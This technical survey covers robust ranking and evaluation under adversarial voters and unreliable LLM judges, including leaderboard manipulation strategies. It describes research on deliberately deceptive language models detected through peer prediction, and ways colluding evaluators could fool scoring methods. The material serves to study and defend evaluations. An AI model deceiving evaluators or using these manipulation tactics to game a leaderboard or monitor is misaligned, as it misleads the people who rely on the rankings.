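The bound describes what is possible in principle, but it is of very little use for a real leaderboard. For 200 items, it requires at least 530 voters per pair if a fifth of the voters are bad, and about 4,800 if two fifths are. Even if all items were equally strong, the bound would fall below 100% only when the number of items had about 1.5 million digits. According to the paper, the filter can't remove anyone at the threshold used in the proof until there are more than 10²¹ items.

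The simulations used a looser threshold. The algorithm had about half the error of Rank Centrality against the strategy that hurt it most, in which all bad voters followed the same random order. The tests covered four fixed strategies. An attacker who knew the looser threshold could stay just inside it, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

The method also needs voters who will compare one item with all its rivals. A company can ask this of a language-model judge, but not of a visitor to Chatbot Arena, who may never return. Most existing datasets don't record who cast which vote, so the team tested the method on real preferences with 5,000 people's complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The filter reduced the error for most strategies and shares of bad voters, but it improved the order of the sushi only a little, because half of them were almost equally popular.

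### Undoing inverted votes

If the operator knows how bad voters behave, they can correct for them without identifying anyone. Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, assume that bad voters invert the true odds. Where honest voters choose A over B 80% of the time, bad voters choose A 20% of the time. If a fifth of the voters are bad, A wins 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% of all votes. The operator who knows α can reverse this:

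true share = (observed share − α) / (1 − 2α),

which gives (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8. An ordinary ranking method then works on the corrected shares.

The correction enlarges the random error in the votes, so the operator needs more of them. Suh and colleagues show that the number needed to find exactly the K best items grows in proportion to

n log n / ((1 − 2α)² × Δ²),

where Δ is the gap in strength between the last item inside the top K and the next one, divided by the largest strength. No method can do better by more than a constant factor. Voters who choose at random cost much less, since (1 − α)² then replaces (1 − 2α)².

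| Bad fraction | Extra votes if bad voters invert the odds | Extra votes if they choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 times as many | 1.6 times as many |
| 40% | 25 times as many | 2.8 times as many |
| 45% | 100 times as many | 3.3 times as many |

If the operator doesn't know α, a statistical method can estimate it from the votes, but the guarantee becomes weaker. The number of votes it requires grows with 1/(1 − 2α)⁴, which is 625 when the bad fraction α is 40%. It is not known whether a better method could avoid this loss.

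The assumption about how voters behave matters more than the number of votes. Suppose a fifth of the voters are hostile and care about only one pair, in which A deserves 60% of the votes against B. They always vote for B, so A gets 48%. The correction changes this to 47%, and B still wins. On other pairs, they vote honestly to avoid attention, and the correction turns an accurate 80% into 100%. The method handles voters who misread the instructions and click the wrong button better than it handles attackers.

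### False results for whole pairs

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal et al., 2020) counts corrupted pairs instead of corrupted voters. For each pair, the operator receives the share of votes that one item won. An adversary who knows everything may change or delete some of these results, or add new ones.

One of their examples has five items with strengths of 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21 and results for seven pairs. The adversary changes the three results that link items 1 and 2 to items 3, 4 and 5. The data now fit strengths of 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12 perfectly, which moves item 1 from last place to second. Four of the seven results are unchanged, but nothing in the data shows that anyone has interfered.

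From this they derive that, with enough votes per pair, the true strengths can be recovered if and only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, honest results outnumber false ones among the pairs that link the groups. In the earlier example with A, B and C, only one pair links A to the other items, so whoever controls that pair controls A's place. Two public datasets also contained divisions where a single false result was enough to break this condition, so the team had to use other datasets for its tests.

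Comparing pairs at random avoids such weak links. The condition then becomes that the adversary corrupts less than a quarter of the pairs involving any one item. The limit is a quarter rather than half because the adversary can concentrate on the pairs that link two groups of items. If the groups are equal in size, about half of each item's pairs link it to the other group, so corrupting a quarter of all its pairs is enough to corrupt half of those links.

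Agarwal and colleagues find false results by using the fact that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 4 to 1. If the data show even odds between A and C, at least one of the three results in this loop is false. A program gives every pair a suspicion score, keeping the total as low as possible while making the scores around each inconsistent loop add up to at least 1. It then discards the pairs with high scores and ranks the items from the rest.

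This algorithm estimates the strengths about as accurately as it would from clean data, but the proof holds only when the corrupted share is far below a quarter. Even if the platform compares every item with every other, the limit is 0.8% of each item's pairs, which is less than one pair per model on a leaderboard of 100. In simulations with 50 items, the algorithm withstood more corruption than that, while the error of the standard methods rose steadily with the corrupted share.

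*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) applies a related idea to the comparisons that companies use to train language models. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the table of all pairwise results has a simple structure, and an algorithm can separate scattered false entries from it. The number of false results allowed per answer grows in proportion to the number of answers, but by the constants in the paper it is less than one for every 1,000 answers.

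| Result | What is corrupted | How much | What the method recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datar and colleagues | Voters, who may vote in any way | Less than half | All strengths, with a slowly shrinking error |
| Suh and colleagues | Voters, who invert the true odds | Less than half | The exact set of the K best items |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Results for whole pairs | Under 25% of each item's pairs in theory, at most 0.8% with the algorithm | All strengths, about as accurately as from clean data |
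| Nguyen and colleagues | Results for whole pairs | Under 0.1% of each answer's pairs | A ranking close to the true one |

A limit on the share of bad voters isn't comparable to a limit on the share of corrupted pairs. If 1% of voters are bad and each pair gets 100 votes, about 63% of pairs get at least one bad vote. Datar and colleagues point out that if each of these counts as a corrupted pair, a guarantee about pairs can hold only when a very small share of voters are bad. But an attacker who concentrates on one rarely compared pair can falsify its result with a negligible share of all voters.

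### Capping each voter's influence

On a site with thousands of items, each person judges only a few, and some items may have no honest evaluator. If the only voter to score an item is hostile, the median is that voter's score. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires that removing any one voter change no item's score by more than a constant L, instead of requiring an honest majority for every item. Then F hostile voters can't move a score by more than F × L, even on an item that no one else has rated.

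Their voters give scores, but only the relative sizes of the gaps between one voter's scores carry meaning, so the problem is close to ranking. The basic tool is the quadratically regularised median, which is the value z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θᵢ|,

where θᵢ is voter i's score for the item. Each voter pulls the result towards their own score with the same strength, as in an ordinary median. The first term adds a spring that pulls it back to zero. With L = 0.1, a single voter who reports 10, or a million, moves the result to 0.1. Three voters who report 1 move it to 0.3, and it takes ten of them to reach 1. With 20 honest voters at 1, five hostile voters at −10 can't move the result at all.

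Voters also use different scales. Suppose four items deserve −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the voters rate only the first three items, as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half rate only the last three, as 0, 4 and 6. Everyone agrees about the items, but the raw numbers don't show it. The Mehestan algorithm from the same paper brings the scores together in four steps:

1. It stretches each voter's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The two groups now have 0, 1/3, 1 and 0, 2/3, 1.
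2. It compares the gaps that different voters leave between the same two items, and rescales each voter accordingly. Here, both groups leave a gap of 2/3 between the second and third items, so nothing changes.
3. It compares the scores for shared items and shifts each voter up or down. One group is 1/3 higher than the other on both shared items, so the groups move towards each other by 1/6 each.
4. It takes the regularised median for each item. With enough voters, the results are −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6, which have the correct proportions.

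Steps 2 and 3 use averages that also cap each voter's influence. Otherwise, a hostile voter could distort everyone else's scale.

If all voters agree in this way, and any two of them have rated at least two of the same items differently, Mehestan recovers the true proportions once each item has

(8/L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)²

voters. In the example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so L = 0.1 requires 1,280 voters per item. Ten hostile voters could still move an item by up to a full point, when the four items span only 1.33 points. Lowering L to 0.01 limits them to 0.1 points but raises the requirement to 12,800 voters.

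These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, Mehestan recovered the scores well when voters rated enough of the items. Setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when there were no hostile voters and improved it considerably when there were. When each voter rated very few items, Mehestan did worse than stretching each voter's scores and taking the median, because too few voters had items in common.

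### Honest minorities

The cap limits the influence of three specialists as much as that of three saboteurs. If an obscure item has only three raters and all of them rightly give it 1, the regularised median with L = 0.1 still puts it at 0.3. An operator can raise L to give small groups more influence, but this also helps small hostile groups.

Mehestan's exact recovery requires all voters to agree, so a single hostile voter is enough to void it. The cap on the damage that voter can do still holds. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method with capped influence can always recover a preference that only a majority of active voters share.

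Filters are harsher on minorities than caps are. The algorithm from Datar and colleagues assumes that all good voters share one set of strengths. If a fifth of honest visitors prefer short answers, their totals may lie far from the median, and the algorithm may remove them along with the attackers. A capped rule keeps their votes and gives them the same small influence as everyone else's.

*Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) relaxes the assumption that all good raters are alike. Its method looks for the ranking that agrees with the most individual comparisons. Raters may differ enormously in reliability, and the Bradley-Terry model need not hold, but for every pair, each rater must be more likely to choose the better item than the worse one. Careless raters can meet this condition, but hostile raters and honest dissenters don't.

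### How many false votes a claim withstands

All the recovery guarantees above require some limit on the corruption. *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that such results offer no defence against an attacker who keeps inserting votes while the platform collects them. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) avoids assuming such a limit by changing the platform's claim from "A leads B" to "A leads B unless more than a stated number of votes are false".

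The number comes from an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on A at every vote. For example, the gambler might bet 10% of their current money each time, gaining that amount when A wins and losing it when B wins. If A is no better than B and all votes are genuine, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%.

If A wins 600 of 1,000 votes, the gambler ends up with about 3.4 million dollars. A forged vote can multiply the gambler's money by at most 1.1, so 126 forged votes could not have turned 20 dollars into that sum. The platform can therefore certify A's lead against 126 forged votes. Changing an existing vote from B to A does more damage because it adds a win and removes a loss, so the platform can certify the lead against only 60 such changes.

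No method could certify A's lead against much more than 200 forged votes here, because removing 200 of A's wins would leave A and B tied at 400 each. Khosravi and Huo run gamblers with 14 different bet sizes at once, and for long records their certificate comes close to this limit. The certificate holds even if the attacker sees every published number and casts all the false votes in one burst.

The method was applied to 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Among the four pairs shown over time, the order of clearly separated models withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, and the order of the closest pair withstood about 200. When the platform makes claims about all pairs at once, the votes are not enough to certify any order between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

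A separate test added forged votes for models that were slightly worse than their rivals. With 100 forged votes, the usual confidence interval confirmed the wrong order in 40% of trials, and with 400 it did so in every trial. The new certificate confirmed the wrong order in about 1% of trials.

The certificate is the most practical of these guarantees, because it works with ordinary votes and needs no honest majority. The reader still has to judge whether someone could have cast that many false votes, since the platform doesn't know how many there were. The certificate uses only direct votes between the two models, so false votes on other pairs can't affect it. But this means a platform can't certify models that have never been compared directly, such as A and B in the example with three false votes.

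## What can be done when most evaluators are unreliable?

A majority can be wrong without being hostile. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) cites a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, when the capital is Harrisburg.

The median fails once bad evaluators make up half of the total, and so does every other rule that uses only the reports. Suppose 1,000 evaluators rank 100 answers, and only 200 of the evaluators are honest. The other 800 split into four groups of 200, and each group imitates the honest evaluators exactly, including their typical errors and disagreements, but shuffles the answers first. Where an honest evaluator would praise answer 1, one group praises answer 37 and another praises answer 52.

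The operator now sees five groups of equal size that look equally consistent. Any of the five could be the honest one, and the reports would be the same in each case. A rule that uses only the reports must therefore return the same ranking in all five cases, and that ranking can be right in only one. Adding evaluators or answers doesn't help, because the bad groups can imitate a larger honest group just as well. If honest evaluators make up more than half, the rest are too few to imitate a group that large.

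A few trusted judgments from outside the panel can break the tie. Suppose the evaluators mark answers as pass or fail, the honest group is always right, and each of the other four groups is right on half of the answers. The operator checks ten answers at random and rules out any group that got one wrong. Each wrong group has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, so the honest group is the only one left in 99.6% of cases. If the operator's verdicts are right only 80% of the time, about 40 checks reduce the risk of choosing a wrong group to roughly 1%.

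Real data are harder because evaluators usually grade only a few answers each, so the groups aren't visible. A hostile group can also agree with the honest one on almost everything and lie only about the answers it cares about.

### Ranking with a few trusted judgments

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows how to find the honest group even when each evaluator has graded very few items. An organiser wants to pick the best items from a large set, such as the top 10% of a million answers. Each item has a true quality between 0 and 1, by the organiser's own standard. Each evaluator scores a small random selection of items, and so does the organiser.

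The paper uses α for the reliable share of raters, but this report uses α for the unreliable share, so this section writes the reliable share as g = 1 − α. Reliable raters must make independent errors and, on average, give clearly better items higher scores. This lenient definition includes harsh raters, generous raters and even a rater whose pass-or-fail verdicts are right only 60% of the time. The unreliable raters may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. But the organiser scores items only after everyone else has finished, so nobody can adapt to those scores.

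Comparing each rater with the organiser directly would not work. If a rater scores 50 of a million items and the organiser scores 100, the chance that they have even one item in common is about 0.5%. The algorithm therefore uses the pattern of all the scores together:

1. Put the scores in a table with one row per rater and one column per item, with zeros in the blanks.
2. For each rater, estimate which items that rater would place in the top tenth. Choose the estimates that fit the scores best, subject to a limit on how many different opinions the table may contain.
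3. Compare each completed row with the organiser's scores, and keep the best-matching rows, up to a share g of all rows.
4. Average these rows, so that an item selected in 80% of them gets 0.8.
5. Draw a definite list at random, giving each item a chance of inclusion equal to its average. If the list does clearly worse than the average on a second set of the organiser's scores, draw again.

The limit in step 2 caps the table's nuclear norm, which tends to be small when a few patterns explain all the rows. Reliable raters agree on the best items, so one pattern describes all their rows, while each random voter would need a separate pattern. Colluders can create their own pattern, but the cap is loose enough to allow the honest pattern and its copies as well. Step 3 then uses the organiser's scores to choose between the honest pattern and the colluders' pattern.

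Each rater's row may select only a tenth of the items. Without this rule, a spammer who gave half the items top marks and the other half the lowest could have up to ten times the influence of an honest rater who praised only a tenth.

### What the guarantee costs

Let β be the share of items the organiser wants, and ε the acceptable loss in average quality. When there are as many raters as items, the theorem promises success with 99% probability if each rater scores at least a constant times

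1 / (β × g³ × ε⁴)

items, and the organiser scores at least a constant times

log(1/(g × β × ε)) / (β × ε²).

Neither formula contains the number of raters. If raters and items both double, each item still receives the same number of scores, and the same share of them is reliable. The organiser's task is like running an opinion poll, where the sample size needed depends on the desired precision and hardly at all on the population size. If there are more items than raters, the work per rater grows in proportion to the number of items per rater.

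| Change | Scores per rater | Organiser's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable share halved | 8 times as many | Slightly more |
| Acceptable loss halved | 16 times as many | Slightly over 4 times as many |
| Share of items wanted halved | Twice as many | Slightly over twice as many |

Suppose 20% of raters are reliable, and the organiser wants to select the best tenth with a loss of at most 0.1. The formulas give 12.5 million scores per rater and about 6,200 for the organiser, before multiplying by the constants. The paper does not give a value for the raters' constant. For the organiser, the constants in the proof of step 3 alone raise the number to about 1.3 million. If the reliable raters are right only 60% of the time, the number of scores per rater grows 81-fold, because the guaranteed loss is then three times as large for the same ε.

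Given these figures, the theorem can't be used to plan a real evaluation. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number of scores they require from each rater is probably too high, and hope that a sharper analysis would make it grow only as log(1/g) / (min(g, β) × ε²). In this example, that is about 1,600 scores per rater, ignoring constant factors. The theorem is more useful for showing that the organiser doesn't have to grade everything even when most raters are unreliable.

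The guarantee also covers only the average quality of the list. With 100 places and an acceptable loss of 0.1, ten worthless items could replace ten perfect ones without violating it. A group that wants one poor product on the list can lie about that product and rate everything else honestly, and the organiser's random checks would probably miss the lie.

### A short list of answers

An operator without trusted judgments can still narrow the possibilities to a short list. If a panel splits between scores of 3 and 8, for example, the list contains just those two scores. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extends this idea, known as list-decodable learning, to reports with many attributes. If a share g of the reports is reliable, the method returns a list whose length is proportional to 1/g, and at least one candidate on it is close to the truth. With 20%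 reliable reports, five candidates can be enough.

Bad reports that resemble the honest ones can't move the honest average far. Bad reports that differ a lot form separate clusters, and each cluster adds a candidate without corrupting the correct one. The number of trusted judgments an operator needs to choose among m candidates grows only with the logarithm of m. When at least 51% of reports are reliable, a single candidate is enough.

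The right candidate may still be inaccurate. Its distance from the truth is at most a constant times

σ × √(log(2/g) / g),

where σ is the typical error of an honest report in any one direction. For g = 20% and σ = 0.9 points, this is about 3 points before the constant, which is a lot on a ten-point scale. Charikar and colleagues also show that no method can make the error much smaller than σ × √log(1/g), but the best possible result between these limits was unknown. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out the consequence for trusted judgments: if every candidate on the list is inaccurate, choosing the best one still leaves a large error.

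### Later improvements

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows that a much smaller reliable share can be enough for pass-or-fail items. If each rater judges r random items and reliable raters make no errors, the reliable share only has to exceed 1/2ʳ. With ten items per rater, that threshold is 1 in 1,024, and it rises to about 1 in 357 if reliable raters err 10% of the time.

If each rater judges two items and 30% of raters are reliable, the correct pair of verdicts appears in at least 30% of the reports on those items. There are four possible pairs, and they can't all appear in more than 25% of reports, so the operator can rule out at least one without ruling out the correct one. Doing this for every two items leaves only a few ways to grade the whole set that differ much from one another, and the operator can use a fixed number of trusted answers to choose one that is nearly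 right.

At or below the limit, bad raters can make every combination equally common, so that the data contain no information. The method also needs enough raters for every combination of items. With 1,000 items, that means on the order of a million raters if each judges two items, and 10³⁰ if each judges ten.

Zeng and Shen instead use trusted answers to remove bad evaluators. Suppose a panel has 100 evaluators, of whom 20 are honest and never wrong, and all of them judge the same pass-or-fail items. If more than 80 agree on an item, at least one of them is honest, so their answer is right. Otherwise, there are at least 20 evaluators on each side, and one trusted answer exposes at least 20 bad evaluators, who are then removed. After at most four such disputes, only honest evaluators remain. Bad evaluators can avoid removal by answering correctly.

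The theorem also allows honest workers to make mistakes, but only at a rate below g/16, where g is the share of workers who are honest. When 80% of workers are bad, honest ones must be wrong less than 1.25% of the time on any item. The number of trusted answers needed doesn't grow with the amount of data. This approach suits a company that can ask all its model judges the same arithmetic question. Honest judges disagree far too often about essays, so the operator would remove many of them along with the bad ones.

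### Paying evaluators for informative reports

The methods above take the reports as given. Peer prediction tries to make evaluators report honestly by rewarding them based on how their reports relate to other evaluators' reports. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) trace the idea to a 2005 article and apply it to language models.

In the version they use, an expert predicts evaluator B's report twice, once before seeing evaluator A's report and once after. A's payment is

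log P(B's report, given A's report) − log P(B's report).

A earns money if the report makes B's easier to predict, and loses money if it misleads the expert.

Suppose half of all answers are good, and each evaluator who reads an answer judges it correctly 80% of the time. Two honest evaluators then agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Before seeing A's report, the expert assigns a 50% probability to each verdict B could give. After seeing it, the expert raises the probability that B's verdict matches A's to 68%. If one unit of payment is a dollar, A earns log(0.68/0.5), or 31 cents, for a match and loses 45 cents for a mismatch.

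| What A does while B is honest | Share of matches | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the answer and reports honestly | 68% | +6.6 cents |
| Reports without reading | 50% | −6.9 cents |
| Reads the answer and reports the opposite | 32% | −20.5 cents |

A's best choice is to be honest if B is honest, and vice versa. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. Reading an answer is also worthwhile if the effort it takes is valued at less than about 13 cents.

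Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If both evaluators call every answer good without reading it, and the expert still expects honest reports, the evaluators' reports always match and each evaluator earns 31 cents. The mechanism therefore also pays the expert for accurate predictions. An expert who knows that everyone says "good" learns nothing from evaluator A's report, so A's payment falls to zero. Even then, neither evaluator can gain by starting to read, because the other's report never changes.

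Qiu and colleagues restate a theorem that no other equilibrium pays more than the honest one, assuming everyone has the same beliefs about how the reports are related. The theorem leaves out the cost of effort. If reading costs 10 cents per answer, honest evaluators lose 3.4 cents on average, and both would be better off not reading. They would also be paid the same as for honest reports if they swapped "good" and "bad" and the expert knew it. Payments based only on agreement can't determine what the words mean, for the same reason that no rule can identify the honest group when the majority is bad.

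Peer prediction also assumes that evaluators care about the payment. In this example, a saboteur who reports the opposite of the truth gives up about 27 cents per report, or about 2,700 dollars for 10,000 false reports. A company might be willing to pay that for a better place on an important leaderboard. The saboteur can reduce the cost by lying only about that company's answers.

### Peer prediction with language models

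Qiu and colleagues replace the evaluators with the models under test. Each model answers the same question, and an answer's score depends on how much it helps a small language model, which acts as the expert, predict the other models' answers. Nobody has to know the correct answer to do the scoring.

They used this score to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that they had first trained to deceive. The answers to compare came from four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. The full set contained 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. Training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost, and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

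In tests of evaluation alone, weaker experts often detected deception better than stronger ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert relies heavily on another model's help only when it can't work out the answer itself. Ordinary model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

However, the method is sensitive to the choice of expert. In tests pairing six experts with six models, the honest copy scored higher than the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers scored slightly higher than right ones, whereas a plain judge of that size did reasonably well. Results also varied by subject. Average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), barely in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

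The team recommends testing candidate experts on a small set of questions with known answers. This is sensible, but it requires the trusted judgments that peer prediction was meant to replace.

The theorems cover one participant lying alone. In a separate test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed with three. Using a weak expert may therefore help honest answers score higher against a bad majority that doesn't plan its answers, but the symmetry argument still applies to a majority that does.

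Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler score that a model can produce without reporting probabilities. They show a critic model two texts and ask whether both are about the same source, such as the same news article. Half of the pairs really are, and the other half are shuffled. The score is

share of real pairs recognised + share of shuffled pairs recognised − 1.

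If the critic recognises 80% of real pairs and 90% of shuffled ones, the score is 0.7. If two reviewers lazily call every paper interesting and well written, the score is close to 0, because their reviews of the same paper look no more alike than their reviews of different papers. With a perfect critic, a reviewer can't raise the score by distorting their report, because the distortion can only remove information about the source.

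The experiments covered translations, summaries and peer reviews in ten datasets, with about 30 simulated writers in each, some of whom manipulated their texts or made little effort. The new score clearly separated good writers from bad ones on all ten. When the same model judged directly which text was better, without seeing the source, it did so on only four and rated the bad writers higher on three.

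Detecting a single bad text was harder. The researchers measured how often a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair with one bad text, where 50% is chance. The rate was between 70% and 77% for translations and summaries but only 54% for peer reviews, the task closest to evaluation. On one set of summaries, the rate stayed above 70% when the researchers disguised the texts with changed capital letters, padding or inserted codes. The rate for a model judge that saw the source was between 54% and 67% under the same attacks.

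These attacks changed only the surface of the texts. Robertson and Koyejo did not test writers who add details from the source to increase the overlap. For example, two colluding reviewers could each copy a few sentences from the paper's abstract, and the critic would detect the shared source every time, even if neither reviewer had judged the paper.

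## Can bad evaluators be found out and given less weight?

Peer prediction pays for each report separately. An operator can also keep a record of every evaluator and give less weight to those who are often wrong. This is easy when the operator knows the right answers. Otherwise, the operator has to estimate both the right answers and the evaluators' reliability from the same votes.

### Reliability without an answer key

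The classic method comes from a 1979 article by A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene. Suppose five judges mark seven answers as pass or fail:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 4 | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
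| 6 | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| 7 | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |

A simplified version of the method works like this:

1. Treat the majority verdicts as correct for now.
2. Count how often each judge is right by that standard. A and B are right on six answers out of seven, and C, D and E on five.
3. Work out the verdicts again, giving more weight to the more accurate judges. A judge who is right six times out of seven has odds of 6 to 1 of being right, and one who is right five times has odds of 2.5 to 1. On answer 7, A and B together give odds of 36 to 1 for a pass, while C, D and E give 15.6 to 1 for a fail. A pass is now more likely, by 2.3 to 1.
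4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the verdicts stop changing.

After the change to answer 7, A and B are right on all seven answers and the others are right on only four. Another round changes nothing, so the two better judges have overruled the majority on answer 7.

The full method uses probabilities instead of firm verdicts. It also estimates each judge's error rates on good and bad answers separately, so a judge who passes nearly everything has little influence when it passes an answer and a lot when it fails one. The method assumes that judges err independently. If C, D and E were copies of one model and always voted alike, they would form the majority on every answer, and the method would rate them as perfect.

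The votes are equally consistent with the reverse of every verdict, in which case A and B were wrong on all seven answers. The operator therefore has to assume that judges tend to pass good answers more often than bad ones. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that for pass-or-fail grades this assumption is enough to rank the models under test, provided that a judge makes the same kinds of errors for every model. An evaluator who favors one company's answers violates that condition.

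When a judge can give three or more different marks, these assumptions are not enough to tell which model is better, even with unlimited data. Suppose a judge gives one model a 2 out of 3 on every answer, and gives another model a 3 on 60% of answers and a 1 on the other 40%. If the judge is accurate, the second model is better, with an average of 2.2 against 2. But if the judge gives a 2 to short answers that deserve a 3, and a 3 to long answers that deserve a 2, the first model is better, with a true average of 3 against 1.6. The judge's marks are identical in both cases. Vossler and colleagues recommend that operators state their assumptions about the judge and check how the ranking changes under different ones.

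### A reliability score for each model judge

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate reliability from comparisons. Their method, BT-σ, adds a number σ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge prefers A to B) = s(A)^(1/σ) / (s(A)^(1/σ) + s(B)^(1/σ)).

If A is twice as strong as B, a judge with σ = 1 prefers A 67% of the time, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A judge with σ = 0.5 prefers A 80% of the time, and one with σ = 4 does so 54% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. A program looks for the strengths and σ values that together best fit all the judges' reports, without using human grades. A judge's influence on the estimated strengths is proportional to 1/σ. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) also extends the Bradley-Terry model to judges who differ in reliability.

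In BT-σ, judges report probabilities instead of votes. The program reads these from each judge model's internal scores for its possible next words, so the method works only with open-weight models. The program shows each pair in both orders and averages the results, which removes any preference for the first or second position. A judge with circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, gets a high σ and little influence.

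Qian and colleagues tested eight judges with at most 9 billion parameters each. The judges compared 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles (SummEval), six replies in each of 60 conversations (Topical-Chat), and the relevance of passages to seven questions (NovelEval). The table gives the rank correlation with human grades, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | NovelEval |
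|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the judges' probabilities | 45.2 | 54.6 | 43.6 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry model | 49.4 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| BT-σ | 50.5 | 59.9 | 46.9 |
| Best single judge | 50.4 | 63.7 | 45.3 |

On the two larger benchmarks, most of the gain over averaging came from the Bradley-Terry model, and estimating reliability added another 1.1 to 1.4 points. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, nearly equalled the weighted panel on SummEval and clearly beat it on Topical-Chat. But BT-σ is designed for operators without human grades, who wouldn't know which judge to pick.

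The weights correlated more strongly with judges' consistency than with their accuracy. On the two larger benchmarks, the correlation between 1/σ and how rarely a judge's preferences formed cycles (such as A over B, B over C, and C over A) was at least 0.90. The correlation between 1/σ and agreement with humans was 0.72 and 0.67. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent, even when the longer answer is worse. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share such a bias, the method can't distinguish them from a majority that is right.

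BT-σ can give a consistent judge more weight even when it disagrees with the others. The BT-σ paper presents this as an advantage but doesn't test hostile judges, who could exploit it. Suppose each honest judge puts the probability that A is better than B at 70%, and one hostile judge reports 100% for B. With simple averaging, three honest judges are enough to keep A ahead. But if σ must be positive, the hostile judge can make BT-σ rank B first against as many as eight honest judges. This happens because the model fits the reported probabilities better by treating all eight honest judges as guessing at random than by treating the very confident hostile judge that way. Capping the reported probabilities at 90% would reduce the number of honest judges that one hostile judge can outweigh from eight to four.

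*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) demonstrates attacks on two older methods that infer the reliability of human workers. Malicious workers, who made up 10% of the total in one test, substantially increased the error by choosing false values based on how the methods calculate their results. Two defenses substantially reduced the damage. One uses a median of weighted averages, and the other removes workers whose influence on the result suggests they are malicious.

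### Trust weights in a network that pays evaluators

A network that runs for months can update each evaluator's weight after every task. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a network. Evaluators score each answer from 0 to 10, and the combined score largely determines how much the node that wrote the answer earns. Evaluators earn more the closer their scores are to the combined score.

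Five language models each answered 200 questions about short texts and summarised 200 news articles. Five small evaluator models then scored how close each result was to a reference answer. A live network wouldn't have these reference answers. True quality was measured by word overlap with the same reference. In each of 5,000 rounds, the simulation drew one answer and three evaluators.

One evaluator tended to give worse answers higher scores, although nobody had corrupted it. Its scores had a correlation with true quality of −0.64 on the questions and close to zero on the summaries. The best evaluator's overall correlation was 0.75. Taking the plain mean of all five evaluators' scores gave only 0.58, while the median gave 0.75 and the trimmed mean 0.73. The median nearly matched the best evaluator without the operator needing to know which one that was.

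Tian and colleagues compared these three rules and a trust-weighted mean under four kinds of manipulation. The table shows how the average reward of the answering nodes changed when four of the five evaluators were bad.

| Manipulation | What bad evaluators do | Mean | Median | Trust-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Add a random amount, up or down | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Boosting | Add a fixed amount | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |
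| Sabotage | Subtract a fixed amount | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Intermittent | Occasionally make a larger change, up or down | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |

The trimmed mean gave the same results as the median, because dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves the middle one. Trust weighting made almost no difference.

The paper gives no other exact figures for attacks, but its charts show results for smaller fractions of bad evaluators. When four of five evaluators are bad, every panel of three has at least two bad members, so no rule could be expected to resist boosting or sabotage. The median does worse than the mean because it usually ignores the honest score when a panel has one. Noise may also do more harm than the small changes suggest, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average over thousands of rounds, even if the network pays the wrong amount for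 many individual answers.

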